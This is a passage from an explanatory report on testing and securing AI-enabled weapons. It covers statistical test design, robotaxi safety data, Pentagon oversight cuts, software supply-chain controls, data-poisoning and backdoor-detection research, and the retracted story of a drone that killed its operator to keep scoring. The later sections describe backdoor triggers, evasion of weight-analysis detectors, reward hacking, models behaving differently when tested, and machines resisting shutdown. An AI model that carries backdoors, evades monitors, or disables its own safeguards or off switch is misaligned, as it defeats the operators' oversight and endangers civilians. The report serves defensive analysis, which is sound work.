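- *w* is the weight of a flight, which is the real frequency of its conditions divided by their frequency in the simulation.

Suppose that one real flight in 1,000 encounters a tractor with a raised loader. Engineers simulate 10,000 flights and put such a tractor in half of them:

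| | Tractor with raised loader | All other flights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real flights | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of simulated flights | 50% | 50% |
| Simulated flights | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong attacks | 2,500 | 0 |
| Weight of each flight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Weighted wrong attacks | 5 | 0 |

The unweighted failure rate is 25%, and the weighted rate is 5 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would give the same answer on average, but 10,000 flights would include only about ten raised loaders and five wrong attacks, and the number of wrong attacks could easily be two or eight by chance. The weighted estimate is far more precise because it is based on 2,500 wrong attacks.

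The correction is accurate only if it uses the right real-world frequency. If farmers raise their loaders mainly at harvest time, the munition might encounter a raised loader on one in 50 flights during the harvest, instead of one in 1,000. Half of those encounters would end in an attack, so the failure rate during the harvest would be 1 in 100.

### What a clean record can prove

A test campaign without a single failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence look for the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. For a large *n*, this gives a simple rule:

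**upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a weapon fails no more than once in 1,000 uses (99.9% reliability), developers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

The rule also applies to the 5,000 flights without a raised loader in the tractor example. None ended in a wrong attack, which shows only that such attacks happen in fewer than about 1 in 1,700 of these flights. If they happened that often, the munition's overall failure rate would be about 1 in 900, more than twice the estimate. Importance sampling reduces uncertainty about the danger engineers chose to examine, but it makes other dangers harder to rule out because they are simulated less often.

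A weapon is likely to pass such a test only if its error rate is far below the limit. If the limit is one wrong attack in 2,000 flights, developers need 6,000 flights without a wrong attack. A weapon that only just meets the limit would have a 5% chance of completing them. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 27,000. A strict statistical test will therefore reject many weapons that meet the limit, which is one reason programmes rarely rely on one.

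The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If developers fly 30 different scenarios 100 times each, with only tiny variations, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would. The upper limit could then be close to 10% instead of 0.1%. Strictly, the count should restart when developers change the software, although a minor correction to the radio code doesn't make earlier tests of target recognition worthless.

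*Formal methods* can sometimes replace large numbers of trials with a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input within a given range. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, one tool has verified safety properties of a neural network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than the networks behind large language models. Engineers also have to state the property mathematically, which they can do for "never command a turn steeper than 60 degrees" but not for "never attack a civilian".

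### 275 million miles, and the robotaxi record

The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a driverless car is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the American research institute RAND started from the death rate for American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

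Waymo has since driven a substantial part of that distance, though by carrying passengers rather than by testing before deployment. According to its published data, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over those miles, with a one in four chance of causing none. Deaths alone are therefore weak evidence of whether Waymo's cars are safer.

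Counting deaths also requires deciding which ones to include. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo robotaxi, and one person died. A count of all fatal crashes involving robotaxis would include this one, even though the robotaxi was stationary.

Injuries are more informative than deaths because they are more common. An outcome 20 times as frequent as death needs a twentieth of the distance, about 14 million failure-free miles. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, up to September 2025, showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

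These differences are large, and insurance data show the same pattern. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. But Waymo took part in all of this research, and its cars operated mainly in cities with little snow. The human figures also needed adjustment because drivers don't report every minor crash. Only very large errors could explain a difference of 80% or 90%, so the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on these roads is strong. It doesn't show that they would do so elsewhere, or that another company's cars are equally safe.

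Weapons developers have no source of evidence comparable to the millions of miles that robotaxis drive among people, where police, insurers and passengers notice when something goes wrong. An army fires few munitions in peacetime, and in war it may not be able to reach the site of an attack to find out who died. Even with a good count, developers would need a human benchmark, such as how often soldiers with conventional weapons attack the wrong people under similar conditions. Armies do not publish such figures in a form that allows a fair comparison.

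### Why simulated results may not transfer

Running a simulation millions of times reduces statistical uncertainty but doesn't correct errors in its model of the world. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook describes a *reality gap*, which appears when a simulation leaves out uncertainties or interactions that exist in the real world.

Sensors are one source of the gap between simulation and reality. A simulated infrared camera might show a tractor with an evenly warm engine, while a real camera looks through dust at a tractor with a hot exhaust and mud on its bonnet. A person would recognise both tractors, but a neural network may rely on details that people ignore, so a missing detail can change its output even when the simulation looks realistic to the engineers. Timing errors can have the same effect if images reach the software a few hundredths of a second sooner than they would on the real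 munition.

Civilians are harder to simulate than tractors. When people hear a drone, some run away, but others hide in a vehicle, film the drone or run towards someone who is wounded. Their behaviour also changes during a war as they learn what drones do. If a programmer assumes that people always flee, a munition could pass every simulated test and then encounter a family sheltering beside the truck it has selected as a target.

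An enemy can deliberately create the rare conditions in which a weapon fails. In the tractor example, the munition attacks half of the raised loaders it encounters, but they are so rare that its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. An enemy who discovers this could place tractors with raised loaders near every route the munitions take, and the failure rate could rise towards 1 in 2. Importance sampling gives such conditions a low weight because they are unlikely to occur by chance. If a weapon will face an enemy, testers therefore have to look at how badly it fails in its worst conditions as well as on average.

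Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and AI agents have occasionally left their test environments altogether.

Researchers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same scenarios in both. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to select safe and unsafe scenarios involving a driverless car and a pedestrian, then repeated some of them on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing what to test, but it raised many false alarms and missed some real dangers. The number of track tests was small, and both the software and the simulators have changed since then.

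Evidence from weapons is less systematic. Flight tests can lead to large changes even after long simulation. DARPA reported that the teams behind the X-62A's AI pilots changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights. Physical tests can also mislead, as happened with American scatterable mines in Kuwait.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends comparing the spread of simulated and real results as well as their averages, because a simulation can match the real average and still be inaccurate. Suppose that simulated munitions land between one and three metres from their aim point, with an average of two. Real ones also average two metres, but a few land 15 metres away, among people the simulation treated as safe.

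Its AI guidebook proposes a series of simulators. A simple, fast one can run millions of flights, a detailed one can check the simple one's assumptions, and live tests can check the detailed one. But live tests will cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. The guidebook acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulation for conditions that lack live data if the weapon's behaviour may change abruptly there. Test flights over a desert at noon, for instance, could not confirm a simulation's predictions for a village at dusk.

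The gap between test conditions and real ones can also grow after deployment. A farming region may buy a new type of tractor, or an army may start covering its tanks with metal cages that make them look like sheds. Engineers can detect some of this *drift* by comparing images that munitions record in service with those used in training and testing. However, a weapon that explodes on its target must send its images back before impact, and jamming may prevent this.

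### Who tests American weapons

The Department of Defense divides testing into two main stages. *Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are still changing the design, and *operational testing* examines whether ordinary soldiers can use the finished weapon under realistic conditions. The two 2025 guidebooks cover developmental testing. They offer advice without creating new duties, and the autonomy guidebook states that it is not a directive. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out formal procedures for operational tests and took effect two months before the first guidebook came out.

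The office responsible for that manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), independently judges whether new weapons work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. He expected the change to save $300 million a year. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

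The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. GAO found that the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, often outside their fields, and that the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare. That shortage is particularly serious for autonomous weapons, because jamming is the most common reason they lose contact with their operators. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies.

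Weapons receive even less independent scrutiny on the *middle tier of acquisition*, a route that skips some traditional steps so that new equipment reaches soldiers sooner. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programmes. GAO warned that weapons could reach soldiers with undocumented shortfalls, but identified no case of this happening.

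### GAO's review of ten AI projects

In October 2026, GAO published a separate review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The principles, set out in a 2021 memo, call for verifying AI systems and monitoring them while they are in use. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 under development. The ten included software to identify targets and process surveillance data.

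Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to apply the principles. However, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Without monitoring, nobody may notice when conditions drift from those in the tests.

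Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This may be a good sign, since a team that looks for hazards should find some. The four that did not report risks might have safer projects or might have searched less carefully. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten answers are too few to show how common these problems are among 300 projects.

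The office that is supposed to help such teams had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council through which the armed services share advice on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

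### How much testing is worth the delay

Hegseth defended shorter procedures in a November 2025 speech, saying that the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, it would accept more risk that new equipment falls short of expectations to reduce the risk that soldiers have to fight without it.

His counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 applies this reasoning to approvals. Besides restricting repeated safety reviews, it introduces interim approvals. When testing indicates that a system's risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue a conditional or temporary approval so that operators can use it while others finish the paperwork. ExecutiveGov reports several related rules:

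- An office must use test results that another service or federal agency has already accepted for the same equipment and use.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- If an office has not answered a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's front office.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force.

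The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems and leaves the rules for using them in operations unchanged. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, explains that many of these systems will protect bases and infrastructure inside the United States. The people most exposed to a mistake may therefore be local residents or passengers on a passing aircraft.

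Delaying deployment can lead to deaths. Suppose that drones kill one soldier a month at a base, that a new defence would stop them, and that further testing would take six months. Six soldiers would die during the wait. If the extra tests had a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 20 people, they would save two lives on average, so it would be better to deploy the defence at once. With a 50% chance, they would save ten lives on average, and it would be better to wait. But nobody knows how likely a serious flaw is until someone has done a good deal of testing.

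Slow testing can also produce outdated evidence. In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and jammers within weeks, so a year-long test may show that a weapon works against equipment the enemy no longer uses. The rule against duplicate reviews is reasonable when the weapon, software and conditions are the same, because repeating another service's test then adds little.

Caution matters more when a mistake would be hard to detect or reverse. An army may never learn that its munition attacked a farmer, whereas soldiers quickly notice when a defence fails to stop a drone. A fault can also affect every copy of a weapon before anyone discovers it. The new rules may also push officials towards approval, because a rejection requires a signed explanation, and Beck and colleagues found that people object less when objecting takes extra work.

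Testing can improve without taking longer. GAO compared Pentagon policy with the practice of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, and found that those companies involve testers from the start and test each version as they develop it. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that most Pentagon spending on weapons goes through programmes whose policies largely omit these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven. Finding that a model misidentifies targets in the second month of development costs much less than finding it after the army has bought 10,000 munitions. This approach needs experienced testers, but the Pentagon has been cutting their number.

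An interim approval could be a careful compromise if it limited the system to certain locations, set an end date and required operators to report every error. It would then provide evidence from real use while keeping the possible harm small. But the evidence would accumulate slowly. After 100 uses without an accident, the 3/n rule would show only that accidents happen in less than about 3% of uses.

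## Restricting who can change the software and the model

An operator can use a kill switch when a drone visibly misbehaves, but a drone with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears, such as a symbol painted on a vehicle's roof. By then the drone may be seconds from attacking the wrong target. Testing is unlikely to find the backdoor first, however many flights it includes, because whoever planted it will have chosen a trigger that testers would not think to try. Developers therefore try to keep backdoors out by controlling who can change the data, the code and the trained model.

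### How nuclear weapons are protected from their own crews

In 1960, a group from the U.S. Congress visited NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft that were ready for take-off, with little more than one American sentry to prevent unauthorised use. President Kennedy ordered locks for such weapons in 1962.

The result was the *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. The crew has the weapon and a higher command has the code, so a thief, an ally or a rogue crew holding the weapon cannot use it. Later versions shut down after several wrong guesses. A PAL does not stop someone who has both the weapon and the code, and other devices have to prevent accidental explosions.

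The *two-person rule* requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both. The rule stops a single insider, but not two who conspire or who neglect the same check. In August 2007, several crews in a row at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota failed to check what they were handling. A bomber flew to Louisiana with six nuclear warheads loaded by mistake, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours.

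Armed forces may also resist locks that could delay them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlock codes set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

Software developers use versions of both the two-person rule and the lock. A second person approves each change, and the weapon runs only software with a valid digital signature. But a nuclear weapon may stay the same for decades, while developers change a drone's software every few weeks, so they have to unlock it routinely. The two-person rule also depends on the second person recognising a wrong step. An engineer can check a changed line of code this way but not a retrained neural network, because nobody can recognise a backdoor by reading millions of changed weights.

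### From the first image to the field update

A weapon's software passes through many hands before it reaches the weapon, and each step in the development pipeline needs its own control:

| Step | Who could tamper | Main control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | An image supplier, or anyone who can edit a website that developers copy | A record of where each item came from | Harmful data from a trusted source |
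| Labelling | A contractor who marks tractors as tanks | Two people label each image separately | A mistake in the instructions both follow |
| Training | An engineer who adds data or swaps the finished model | Logged training runs, with different people preparing the data and running the training | A backdoor already present in a downloaded model that developers build on |
| Code review | A programmer, or someone who has stolen a programmer's password | A second person approves each change | Harmful code that looks like an honest mistake |
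| Build | Anyone with access to the build server | Reproducible builds | Harmful instructions in the source code itself |
| Signing | Anyone who holds or steals the signing key | A key in a tamper-resistant device that two people must unlock | Harmful software that both people believe is genuine |
| Loading | A maintenance technician, or a thief | A signature check at start-up | Altered hardware that skips the check |
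| Field updates | An intruder in the update network | Signatures, version numbers and gradual release | A backdoor in a properly signed update |

The *build* turns source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a weapon runs. In a *reproducible build*, the same source code always produces an identical file. Two teams can build the program on separate machines and compare the files, and any difference means that something interfered with one of the builds.

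Tampering at this step can affect many users at once. In July 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in the build process of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding tool, and added an instruction to wipe users' systems. The official version, which had over 964,000 installations, carried the instruction for two days. War on the Rocks reports that only a syntax error by the attacker prevented the instruction from doing damage.

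Developers calculate a *hash* of the finished file, a short number that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. They then sign the hash with a secret key, much as headquarters can sign commands to its munitions. When the weapon starts up, it recalculates the hash, checks it against the signature, and stays locked if the two don't match.

A valid signature proves that a file came from the holder of the key and has not changed since, but not that the file is safe. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had broken into the build system of the American company SolarWinds. The company had signed the hackers' backdoor along with its own product, and up to 18,000 customers had installed it. Building the software again on a clean machine and comparing the two versions would probably have revealed the change.

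Reproducible builds work less well for trained models. Two training runs with the same code and data can produce slightly different weights because of small differences in how processors round and order their calculations, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Matching weights can also be unsafe, since retraining on poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor.

Updates in the field also need version numbers, so that an enemy cannot load an old version with a known flaw but a genuine signature, much as it could replay an old stop command. Gradual release, in which a few weapons receive the update first, limits the damage from mistakes that appear quickly. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tampered with it. A gradual release would have exposed that error, but it would not expose a backdoor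 whose trigger had yet to appear.

### The insider and the second reviewer

Restricting access keeps most outsiders away, but it does little to stop people who have earned access. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of affected computers. The script that activated the backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code, where other programmers were more likely to look.

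A second approval helps less against a malicious programmer than the nuclear comparison suggests, because the programmer can succeed without an accomplice if the reviewer misses the change. If reviewers miss a well-disguised backdoor half the time, requiring a second person's approval halves the risk. Requiring a third person's approval halves it again only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

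*Separated duties* make the insider's task harder by giving each person control over only one step. For example, an engineer who prepares training data cannot approve the finished model, and the person who signs the model cannot alter it. An insider must then get harmful changes past people who work with different tools and records. But in a small company one engineer may do all of these jobs, and an army that wants its software quickly may not insist on more staff.

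### How much poisoned data is enough

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without access to the developer's systems, by adding harmful examples to the data from which the model learns. This is called *data poisoning*. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

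The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each document began with ordinary writing, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random words and word fragments. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

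One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

Producing gibberish is harmless compared with attacking a civilian vehicle, and it is easy to teach a model. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a finished product. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

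But they did implant a more dangerous behaviour during *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model to a task. They taught Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Weapons developers are likely to use fine-tuning because it is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and contractors often supply the data.

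None of these experiments involved a model that recognises vehicles, so 250 is not a safe guess for the number of images needed to corrupt a munition. The results do show that developers shouldn't rely on a large dataset to dilute a small amount of poison. They may have to inspect it instead. If an attacker adds *k* poisoned items and an inspector checks a random fraction *f* of the data, the chance of examining at least one of them is:

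**P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ**

With 250 poisoned images and a 1% sample, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned image is about 92%. A larger dataset doesn't change this figure, but its sample takes longer to check. One per cent of a million images is 10,000, which an inspector could check in about 28 hours at ten seconds each. One per cent of the text used to train a large language model would take a person decades to read. The inspector also has to recognise a poisoned image, which is easy when a tractor is labelled as a tank but harder when a correctly labelled tank has an unusual mark on its roof.

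Anthropic argues that data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get poisoned data into the training set than to produce enough of it. If so, it is more useful to control where the data comes from than how much of it there is.

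### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

An army that buys a trained model may never see its training data, so it has to inspect the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, spent several years on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research groups wrote programs to detect the backdoored ones without seeing the test models beforehand.

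*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the inspectors have similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. *Trigger inversion* runs the model and works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew.

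False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model that often confuses two objects can look like a sabotaged one. Models also learn faulty shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an enemy can exploit these like deliberate backdoors. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible triggers, and some may be as subtle as a topic of conversation.

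A munition's image recogniser is usually much smaller than a language model, so inspecting it is more promising. But inspectors would still need a collection of comparable models, and few armies are likely to have such a collection for a new design.

Methods for language models have improved since. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) exploits this. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks whether any phrase in them has an unusual effect on the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about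 20%.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It needs the model's files and works less well when the hidden behaviour varies, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images. A classifier that outputs only a label has no text to reproduce, so the method may not transfer to it. Some triggers may also leave few traces in what a model writes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional world. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was at all related to it.

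Attackers can also adapt once they know how a detector works. The weight analysis method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. It found none of the 16 backdoors for which the attacker changed which parts of the model the training altered, and these backdoors were just as effective.

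Another approach is to monitor the model's internal signals for signs that a backdoor has activated. Reese and colleagues trained simple detectors, called *linear probes*, on 40 language models. The median score of the best probe for each backdoor was 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the training examples contained the trigger, which a real defender would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites similar success without examples of the trigger in other backdoored models, though researchers had planted those backdoors themselves. On a weapon, such a probe could serve as a runtime monitor that locks the warhead when it detects an active backdoor.

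Even after engineers find a backdoor, no known method is certain to remove it without harming the model's normal performance, according to Reese and colleagues. It is safer to discard the model and train another on checked data, but this may take weeks, which is too long for an army at war.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

AI tools are another source of code changes. The September rules in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) encourage developers to use these tools but treat AI-generated code as unverified. All such code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. A person must also approve any safety-critical change, such as one to an interlock, and any change to security-critical functions.

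Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, observes that developers stay fully accountable for the software they build with AI tools, which suggests that individuals could face consequences if something goes wrong. Developers must also record which models and important datasets they used to write or test the software. If a coding tool is later found to have a backdoor, this record would help investigators find the affected programs. Developers may not put non-public military code into an AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on the Pentagon's own systems, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn where the code is weak.

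The instruction applies many of the controls described above to software in general. It requires each program to have a list of its components and a verifiable record of where it came from and how it was built. Officials choosing outside components must consider whether they are signed and have reproducible builds, and whether a foreign adversary might influence the supplier.

Its rule on safety-critical changes is weaker than the nuclear two-person rule, because it allows the developer who asked the AI for the code to review it. That developer has already decided what the code should do and may read it less critically than a colleague would. Writing a thousand lines with an AI tool also takes only minutes, while checking them properly may take a day.

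Teams at a naval weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it goes into use, according to an official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This suggests that review there is more than a formality, though it doesn't show how many faults remain in the 30% they accept. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for military programmers, cites research linking quality to how organisations design their oversight rather than to how much AI they use.

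The instruction also doesn't cover software developed with research or prototype funding until it enters acquisition or operational use. Many autonomous weapons begin as prototypes, and although reviewers can examine old code once the rules apply, they can't reconstruct a record of who supplied the training images if nobody kept one. A bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would close part of this gap by requiring routine testing and information security for prototypes as well as deployed systems.

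The instruction requires trained models to be benchmarked for performance before deployment and monitored continuously afterwards. These checks should reveal a model that has become worse at recognising tanks. But a backdoored model would pass, because it performs normally on any benchmark that doesn't contain its trigger.

### The costs of restriction, and the case for independent audit

Tighter access slows repairs. Suppose engineers discover that a munition mistakes a tractor for a tank once in 2,000 flights, and an army launches 200 a day. If the correction takes ten days to pass through review and signing, the army can expect one more wrong attack in that time, unless it stops using the munition. It could help to let a small team remove a target type at once, while still requiring full review for any change that lets the weapon attack more things. However, an insider could use this quicker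 route to disable a weapon that soldiers depend on.

Restriction also reduces the number of people who might notice a problem. Andres Freund, the engineer who discovered the XZ Utils backdoor, didn't work on the project. He noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than usual, and he could investigate because the software was open to anyone. Outsiders can't inspect the code of a secret weapon program this way. The Pentagon instruction offsets this a little by having military code shared within the department, where more engineers can read it. A developer can let more people read the code without letting them change it.

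The more serious drawback of restricting access is the power it gives to the few who keep it. If five people can sign software for every armed drone in a country, an enemy has only five people to bribe or threaten. Those five could also plant a backdoor, for themselves or for a political leader, that makes the drones ignore certain people or obey a private command. Requiring two of them to agree offers little protection if they were all chosen for loyalty to the same person. Courts have already had to consider whether one supplier, Anthropic, could change a model after delivery, but the same question arises about government officials.

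Independent auditors are the best answer to these objections, if they can inspect everything without being able to change it. They could rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes, trace a sample of training images to their origins, and scan the model for backdoors with methods the developer doesn't know in advance. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated testing team or certification body for AI in critical systems. The Pentagon instruction requires periodic, independent government tests of cybersecurity, but these tests need not include a search for backdoors in a model's weights.

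The army could also check the auditors with blind tests like TrojAI's. A separate team could plant backdoors in copies of a weapon's model, mix them with clean copies and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors found few, the army would have reason not to rely on their report of no backdoors. Even a high score would apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the team had thought of.

Auditors need security clearances, scarce skills and access to secrets, which makes them targets for spies too. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office show that a government can also weaken its own inspectors. An audit covers only one exact version of the software. To keep unaudited versions out, designers could build the weapon to accept only files signed by both the developer and the auditor. That would extend the two-person rule to two organisations, but an urgent correction would have to wait for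 both.

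## When the AI can act on its own safeguards

Access controls and audits guard against people who tamper with a weapon. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a drone that overcame its own controls. He said the Air Force had trained it in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile launchers. The drone earned points for each launcher, but a human operator sometimes forbade an attack, so, he said, it killed the simulated operator. When the trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

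The story spread quickly, but Hamilton soon corrected it, admitting that he "mis-spoke" (The War Zone, *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was*). The drone came from a thought experiment outside the military, and the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, even in simulation. Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment originated (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagreed. He says in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) that it could not have happened as described and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would have caught it.

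The story depends on how the trainers award points. Suppose that a drone faces ten launchers worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. The table shows its score under three rules:

| What the drone does | Points for every launcher | The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | Points only for approved launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
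| Kills the operator first, then attacks all ten | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first, then attacks all ten | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The penalty stops only the behaviour the trainers thought of. Awarding points only for approved attacks removes the drone's reason to silence the operator, but gives it a reason to obtain more approvals. For example, it might learn to film launchers from angles that hide an ambulance parked behind them.

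The story also assumes that the drone can benefit from silencing its operator. If its weapon stays locked until someone approves an attack, killing the operator leaves it locked. Destroying the tower helps only if the drone may attack whenever it receives no order to stop. A drone that needs a regular signal from the tower would lock its weapon when the signal stopped. The War Zone asked why the trainers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks, and whether the drone had a separate kill switch. Hamilton was right that a badly chosen reward can lead a drone to try to silence its operator, but the drone would also need access to its own safeguards to act on that aim.

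Safety engineers normally assume that a failing part does not plan. Suppose a controller starts a forbidden attack once in 2,000 flights, and the abort receiver fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a forbidden attack that nobody can abort happens once in 2 million flights. But if the controller can disable the receiver, and does so whenever it starts such an attack, it happens once in 2,000. The controller is then a common cause of both failures, so a more reliable receiver would make no difference.

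### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a goal usually cannot achieve it once it is off, so almost any goal can give it a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody programs it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument and uses a simple game to find out when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

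The machine moves first and has three choices. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.8, and −20 with a probability of 0.2:

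- **Acting** is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- **Switching off** is worth 0.
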